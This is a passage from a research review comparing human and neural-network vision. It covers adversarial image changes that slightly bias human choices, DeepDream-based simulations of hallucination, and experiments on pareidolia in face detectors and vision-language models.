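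Their experiment most relevant to feature visualisation used static made by starting with random pixels and following the gradient of a class, which is close to activation maximisation without regularisation. Participants saw three such images and had to choose the one that matched a class. They did no better than chance overall, and no single image was matched significantly more often than chance. The static that people could partly decipher in Zhou and Firestone's experiment was different. It came from an evolutionary algorithm, and on close inspection it often contained a small object near the centre.

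Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants recognised most of the images. They compare the experience to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier has to choose a label from its list, so its output can't distinguish between looking like a dog and being one. The "What is this?" experiment doesn't show whether participants recognised the images, since they still had 48 labels to choose from and could pick the least bad one.

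They also suggest that people may fail to decipher the faintest changes because of the limits of their eyesight, not because of how they recognise objects. Some changes are too small to alter any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes when somebody changes an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. The limits of eyesight therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they could still explain why people miss the faintest changes.

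### Changes that bias a choice

A small change to a photograph could influence people even if they cannot say what it is meant to look like. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on people who had very little time, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten convolutional networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another system. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the changes could not rely on detail that people would miss.

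Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten noise masks, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The changes to the photographs shifted pixels by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels, which is easy to see. For comparison, participants also saw photographs with the same change turned upside down, which kept its strength the same but broke its alignment with the picture.

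The changes influenced people's choices, but according to Dujmović and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points compared with unaltered photographs. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and the same number of people. Errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common with the aligned change than with the inverted one (95% confidence interval). The two teams overlap and many details match, so the data may be the same, and the experiment should not count as an independent replication.

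A change could also raise the error rate just by covering up a dog's features, without making the picture more like a cat. About 50 other people classified similarly altered pictures of cats and dogs with no time limit, and they were wrong 13.5% of the time with the aligned change and 8.9% with the inverted one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covering up features may explain some of the original effect.

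Their later experiments avoid this problem. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, with changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. In one experiment, with 389 people, a photograph of an omelette, for example, might have one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others. If one version was merely noisier, people should have no reason to switch their choice when the question changed.

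With changes of two brightness levels, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. A network that had played no part in making the changes did so 85.3% of the time. To see how small the human effect is, suppose that the change determines a share d of the choices and the rest are coin tosses. Agreement is then

d + (1 − d)/2

An agreement of 52% gives d = 0.04, so the change would decide one choice in 25. For the network, d is about 0.71. People's bias grew with the size of the change and averaged 5 to 7 points across the four sizes.

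Veerabadran and colleagues found the bias in every class they tested, and no sign that a few odd images were behind the small effect. However, the networks poorly predicted which images would sway people most. Across images, the correlation between the bias in people and that in a separate network was only 0.18.

Participants made relatively few errors when they classified single images, even with changes of 16 levels, and they did not mistake the omelette for a cat. The experiment therefore shows that the changes consistently influenced how people compared images, but it gives no reason to think that people saw a different object.

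This qualifies the claim that people don't use non-robust features. People seem to use them a little, at least when nothing else separates the two pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Changes made with a convolutional network and with a transformer both biased people, so the overlap does not depend on an architecture that resembles the visual cortex. In a direct comparison, people found the transformer's changes, which contained more edges, more convincing. People also tended to prefer the image whose change had the stronger edges. Part of the bias may therefore come from faint outlines, which people could notice probably without any sensitivity to subtle statistical regularities.

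### Changes that alter what people see

The strongest evidence of overlap comes from robust networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, reports that small-norm image changes from a robust network can strongly alter the category people see and can steer them towards a chosen one, while changes of this size from an ordinary network do not. The "wormholes" are these short routes from an image of one category to an image that people assign to another.

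A change with a small norm can still be visible. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a change with a norm of 3 spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers alters each by 3/√150,528 ≈ 0.008, or about two brightness levels. If the same change is concentrated in a patch of 30 by 30 pixels, which has 2,700 numbers, it alters each by 3/√2,700 ≈ 0.058, or about 15 levels, which may be enough to sketch an ear or a beak. Tausani and colleagues found that the changes from their robust network had recognisable content and did not look like noise.

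The paper shows that a robust network can redraw part of a picture with small changes, and that people agree about what the new picture shows. It does not show that people are fooled by the static that fools ordinary networks. The paper treats its estimates as lower bounds, because a network that modelled human vision better might find even smaller changes. It also leaves open whether every image can be moved into every other category in this way.

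A robust network can evidently share a lot with human vision and still ignore things that people need, since its late-layer metamers remain hard to recognise. The two results are compatible because they concern different images. The metamers start from noise and can become any image that the network treats as equivalent to the original photograph, whereas the other images are photographs changed slightly in a direction that matters to the network.

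### Images optimised for neurons

Researchers have also optimised images for neurons in animals' brains. They can't calculate a gradient from a living neuron back to the pixels, so they have used two substitutes.

One way to find images that strongly activate a neuron is an evolutionary search with an image generator. Researchers show a monkey a batch of images, record how strongly the neuron fires, keep the generator settings that worked best and vary them to make the next batch. According to Tausani and colleagues, Ponce and others used this method, called XDREAM, in 2019 to find effective images for neurons in the primate visual pathway. Those neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway. Some of the images resembled animals or people the monkey knew, and others were combinations of shapes, colours and textures with no obvious category.

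The other substitute is a computer model of the neurons. Researchers fit the model to recorded responses, optimise an image for it by following the gradient, and then show the image to the animal. Bashivan and others did this in 2019 for V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex, and made its neurons more active than natural images did. Tausani and colleagues point out that this method is only as good as the model. The image's effect on the real neurons remains a prediction until somebody records from them.

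Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Yuan and others fitted a network to face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded to the alterations as predicted, though the changes were not subtle. In 2023, Ding and others used a similar model to study invariance in the mouse visual cortex, looking for images that strongly activate the same neuron but differ from one another as much as possible. This is closer to searching for metamers (different images that produce the same response) than for the one image that activates the neuron most.

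These results make it less surprising that an optimised image can excite a unit in a network more than any photograph does, since real neurons respond in the same way. They also support the claim that the image that most excites a unit need not depict a nameable object. But they don't show that neurons fail to respond to static, because the generator in the evolutionary search was unlikely to produce it. A strong response from one neuron also doesn't reveal what the animal sees, because that depends on many neurons together.

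### Experiments that would settle the dispute

The clearest test of whether people see an object in an image is to ask them to name it without offering any labels. They would then very rarely be right by chance, and they could not use a colour or a curve to rule out the other options. The same participants could then choose from a list of labels and compare pairs of images, which would show how much of the agreement in earlier studies came from the task. To make the list fair, other people should choose the alternative labels before anyone knows which label the network gave.

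The images should also separate evidence that networks share from faults specific to one network. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both made their changes using several networks, which favours shared evidence. Nakkiran's attack favours specific faults, because it fools one network while ten others still give the right answer. If people are sensitive to shared evidence, changes made using several networks should bias their answers, while Nakkiran's should leave them at 50%. If both had the same effect, something else would be responsible, such as a difference in visible noise.

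Such a test would need about 5,600 choices for a bias of two percentage points to be three standard errors from chance, since the standard error for n independent choices between two options is √(0.25/n). A small experiment in which people perform at chance can't rule out an effect of the size that Veerabadran and colleagues found.

The missing experiment for metamers is simpler. Researchers could show people the images that Lukas and colleagues matched in several networks, using the 16-category task from Feather and colleagues. If people recognised them about as well as photographs, the earlier failures would have come mainly from the peculiarities of single networks. If people still failed while new networks succeeded, the networks would share something that human vision lacks.

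## DeepDream, hallucination and faces seen in objects

Unlike optimised static, DeepDream pictures are full of dogs and eyes that anyone can see. They also look much like the visions people describe after taking psychedelic drugs, so some researchers have used DeepDream to simulate hallucinations. Others have used photographs of clouds and household objects to compare pareidolia in people and networks. In both cases, seeing the likeness is much easier than finding out whether people and networks respond for the same reasons.

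### Watching DeepDream in virtual reality

In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2017), Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues wanted to study hallucination without a drug's many other effects. For their system, the Hallucination Machine, they filmed a university campus with a panoramic camera, applied DeepDream to every frame and played the result in a virtual-reality headset, so viewers could look around by turning their heads. The program carried part of each frame's pattern into the next to keep the patterns steady.

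Twelve people watched both this video and the original, and answered 17 questions about their experience after each. Their answers differed on ten questions, including those about patterns, strangeness, vividness and the sense of space. Seven of these differences remained significant after a correction for the number of questions. Unsurprisingly, the DeepDream video felt stranger than the ordinary one, but without a third video distorted just as strongly by some other filter, the study can't show whether DeepDream itself made the difference.

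The team also compared the ratings with those of 15 people who had received psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in an earlier study. They used a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference between the groups than no difference. They took a value above 3 as evidence of a difference and a value below 1/3 as evidence of no difference. Of the 14 questions with psilocybin data, only intensity had a value above 3, with higher ratings for the drug. The other 13 values fell between 1/3 and 3, which is inconclusive. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the experiences were broadly similar, but they had too few participants to establish this.

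People on psychedelics often report that time passes differently, and a second experiment tested whether the video had this effect. Another 22 people learned to associate three tones with one, two and four seconds. While watching the videos, they held down a mouse button for the matching time whenever they heard a tone. Their presses averaged 1.75, 2.41 and 4.38 seconds, and it made no difference which video was playing. The Bayes factor was 0.19, which is evidence of no effect. Strange visions alone therefore don't seem to alter the sense of time, so other effects of psychedelics may be responsible. Alternatively, the DeepDream video may not have been absorbing enough, since people felt less present in its scene than in the ordinary one.

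A later study, *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, repeated the main finding with more people. Its 52 participants rated their experience as more altered after DeepDream videos than after the originals. *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* reports that brain activity becomes more varied during DeepDream video, as other researchers had found with LSD and psilocybin. However, a video full of unfamiliar detail might have this effect without resembling a drug in any other way.

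### Strong expectations and weak evidence

The theory behind the comparison is predictive processing, according to which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will tell it. What a person perceives is a compromise between the prediction and the evidence, with each weighted by its estimated reliability. In the simplest version,

estimate = (ae + bs) / (a + b)

where e is the expected value, s is the value the senses provide, and a and b are the weights. Let 1 stand for a face and 0 for no face, and suppose someone expects a face (e = 1) but there isn't one (s = 0). If a is 1 and b is 4, the estimate is 0.2, and the person sees no face. If the expectation becomes much stronger, so that a is 16, the estimate rises to 0.8. It also rises to 0.8 if a stays at 1 and the evidence weakens until b is 0.25. The theory can therefore explain hallucinations in people with unusually strong expectations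 as well as in people who have lost much of their sight.

In 2017, Suzuki and colleagues treated DeepDream as an example of strong expectations. The network's learned features act as the expectations, and the program imposes them on the photograph. The choice of layer also fits the comparison with hallucination. Lower layers produce geometric patterns and higher layers produce objects, and people's hallucinations can likewise be simple or complex.

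DeepDream differs from hallucination in an important way, because it changes the image and leaves the network as it was. When someone hallucinates a dog in an empty room, something changes in their brain while the room stays the same. Someone wearing the Hallucination Machine headset sees dogs because the screen shows dogs. The headset can show people what a hallucination might look like, but it doesn't make them hallucinate. Suzuki and colleagues call the parallel functional rather than computational.

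DeepDream also lacks the compromise that the theory describes. In the formula, the evidence s pulls the estimate towards what is there. DeepDream's target has no term that keeps the picture close to the photograph, so the changes build on one another as long as the program runs.

A model whose internal activity changed while its input stayed the same would be a better analogy for hallucination than DeepDream, which changes the image. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* (2026) describes such a model, a network trained on handwritten digits, which the researchers could shift gradually from a waking state to a dream-like one. As they increased the shift, the network's activity drifted away from the digit in front of it and acquired extra strokes. At the highest settings, the activity was unrelated to the real digit but still looked roughly like a digit. The content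 of these hallucinations came from the training data, as DeepDream's dogs do.

### Modelling different kinds of hallucination

People with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia often see lifelike people or animals unrelated to the scene. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see similar figures, and often simple patterns. Psychedelic hallucinations tend to look less real and to develop from something already in view. In *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) tried to reproduce these differences by changing the settings of activation maximisation.

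| Kind of hallucination | Uses an image generator to keep the picture realistic | What the search maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia | Yes | One unit, chosen without regard to the photograph |
| Charles Bonnet syndrome | Yes, starting from a photograph blurred in the middle | One unit, chosen without regard to the photograph |
| Psychedelic drugs | No | Everything the layer already responds to, as in DeepDream |

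The team interviewed 22 patients and showed most of them sets of these images. The patients picked only images made with the generator as resembling their hallucinations. But for complex hallucinations, most chose the original photograph or a picture that the program had barely changed. Those with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia chose images produced after an average of three steps out of a possible 1,000. Their choices confirm that such hallucinations look real, but they barely test the model, because an ordinary photograph would have matched the hallucinations just as well.

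In an online survey, people who had recently taken a psychedelic chose pictures made without the generator far more often. The team had planned for 200 participants but got 81, so they call the analysis exploratory. The survey also didn't test DeepDream's contribution to complex hallucinations, because the complex pictures maximised a single class instead of DeepDream's target. That class was either chosen in advance or the one the photograph activated most. Participants rated how independent their complex visions were of the scene on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.16. The model's assumption that psychedelic visions grow out of the scene is therefore only partly right.

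The group has also changed its interpretation of DeepDream. In 2017, DeepDream represented strong expectations. In the 2024 model, it represents a greater influence of sensory input, while the unit chosen in advance represents strong expectations. This fits a different theory of psychedelics, in which the drugs relax high-level expectations and so let lower-level signals through. If the same algorithm can illustrate either theory, we can't use its pictures to determine which one is correct.

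Suzuki (2026) develops the second reading in *Beyond the reducing valve*, proposing that the brain normally hides the features it uses to classify things behind a realistic image of the world, and that psychedelics expose these features. Suzuki accepts that DeepDream alone does not capture lifelike or spontaneous hallucinations, and adds a component that judges whether an image comes from outside or inside the mind.

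The paper proposes an experiment in which people judge whether pictures are real after different numbers of optimisation steps. One prediction is that they will more readily accept pictures made with a generator. Confirming this would be weak support, because generators are trained to make realistic pictures. The geometric patterns are also weak evidence, because earlier mathematical work, which Suzuki mentions, derived such patterns from the wiring of the first visual area of the cortex, without any trained classifier.

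### Templates in pure noise

Pure noise gives a cleaner test of what an observer's expectations contribute, because it contains no evidence. According to Lin and colleagues, people who have been led to expect faces or letters report them in about a third of pure-noise images. To find out whether these reports are guesses, the experimenter averages all the noise images in which the observer reported a face. The average will be an even grey if the observer was guessing, but if the observer was comparing each image with an internal template of a face, it will resemble that template. Gosselin and Schyns used this method in 2003.

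The method is easiest to explain with an observer who takes a weighted sum of the pixels. Let n be the list of pixel values in a noise image, each varying independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Let w be the template, scaled to have a norm of 1. The observer reports a face whenever w · n is above zero. The average of the images reported as faces is then about 0.8w, a faint copy of the template. If the template is spread evenly over 2,500 pixels, each weight has a size of 1/50, so each pixel of the average shifts by 0.016. After 100 reports, the remaining noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, which hides the template. After 40,000 reports, it is 0.005, and the template is visible. Smoothing the average would reduce the number of reports needed.

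For a unit that computes this weighted sum, activation maximisation with a limit on the norm would also produce w. The noise method is thus a kind of feature visualisation, and it can be used on people because it needs no gradient. It has a similar limitation, because human vision does more than take a weighted sum and the average can miss the rest. But it does tie the pattern to a report of a face, whereas the waves that DINOv3 produces on white noise don't depict anything.

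### Illusory faces and animals

Most pareidolia starts from a real resemblance to a face, such as two holes above a slot in an electrical socket. In *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues assembled about 5,000 photographs of objects in which people see faces, and found that face detectors detect these faces far less often than people do. Their experiments suggest that learning to detect animal faces may partly explain why a vision system detects illusory ones. A system that must recognise cats and owls as well as people has to accept a wider range of faces, so it is more likely to mistake a socket for one.

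*Diamonds in the Sky* (Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses, 2026) reports that Gupta and Dobs found that networks trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects can develop a human-like response to illusory faces. If so, pareidolia may be a by-product of learning both tasks, and a network wouldn't need anything specifically human to show it.

Horovicz and colleagues studied the animals people see in clouds. They cut 250 cloud regions out of 50 photographs, and neither CLIP nor a standard object detector detected an animal in any of them. In one cloud, however, 60% of survey respondents saw the sheep or horse that the team's method had predicted.

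That method used a diffusion model to make each cloud look more like each of nine animals in turn. It kept a result only if the detector recognised the animal and the picture still closely resembled the original cloud. Sixty of the 2,250 attempts passed, and the team reports that these predictions agreed strongly with what people saw. The amount a cloud has to change before a detector recognises a horse therefore seems to help predict whether people will see one, even though the detector finds nothing in the original.

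The detectors' failure is also less of a fault than it seems, because a detector that reported a horse in a cloud would be wrong. Like the classifiers that Zhou and Firestone discuss, a detector can't report that something only looks like a horse.

### Calling something human without seeing a face

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested six models that answer questions about pictures on 4,522 labelled regions from Hamilton and colleagues' collection of illusory faces. The models had to put each region into one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. People had read 1,114 of the faces as human-like and the remaining 3,408 as one of the other four types.

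RetinaFace, a face detector, accepted only about 1% of the regions as faces. But when people read a face as non-human, three of the six models still labelled it "Human" between 45% and 56% of the time. On these figures alone, the three models seem to detect faces readily and label most of them as human.

To test this, Chen and colleagues borrowed a method from brain research, which counts a response as face-selective only if it is stronger for intact faces than for scrambled ones. For each of 400 non-human regions, they made three controls from the same photograph: a piece of background, the region cut into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch in the region's average colour. If a model labels a region "Human" because of its face-like arrangement, it should give that label less often to all three controls.

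The table shows the percentage of "Human" answers when the question defined the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face". LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM generate their answers as text. CLIP picks the category whose description best matches the image. The last model, a vision transformer that does not process language, compares the image with the average of the labelled examples in each category.

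| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column but differ in the others. LLaVA-1.5 answers "Human" much less often once the arrangement is gone, so its answer does depend on the face, even though it often gets the kind of face wrong. Qwen2-VL answers "Human" just as often for background and every time for a plain patch. Asked to describe 20 plain patches, it described a person in all of them. It gave the same answers with no image, so they must have come from the question and from what the model had learned about language.

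CLIP's results have a different cause. It must return one of the five descriptions, and "none of the above" describes nothing an image could match. When each category had four descriptions, with concrete ones for "other" such as a texture that is not a face, CLIP labelled the intact regions "Human" more often than any control. SmolVLM rarely used the label "Human", but when it did, the region nearly always contained an illusory face. It also recognised almost all photographs of real faces, so its rare use of the label was not due to a failure to recognise people.

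The wording also had a large effect on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but hardly any on SmolVLM. Given only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of the regions "Human" and was no more likely to give them that label than the controls. A third version of the question mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. With this wording, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 96% of the regions and every plain patch "Human". Qwen2-VL labelled none of the plain patches "Human" when given only the names, but all of them under both other wordings. The same model can therefore appear to have human-like pareidolia or none, depending on how the question is worded.

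Chen and colleagues suggest that models merge "face" with "human face" because most faces in captioned pictures belong to people. This would explain LLaVA-1.5's mistakes about animals, but not Qwen2-VL's answers to plain patches. The study also lacks a human baseline for the controls, because people had labelled only the original faces. We don't know how often they would call a shuffled region "Human" if they had to choose from the same five words.

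All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, LLaVA-1.5, has about 7 billion weights, and the whole experiment ran on a laptop, so the percentages may not apply to current large multimodal models. Size doesn't reliably predict how those models would do, since SmolVLM and Qwen2-VL both have about 2 billion weights and behaved in opposite ways. Researchers can run the test on commercial systems without access to their internals, because they only have to collect the models' answers. The test would be fairer if it also included a question about what the object is, because people who see a face in a socket still know that it is a socket.
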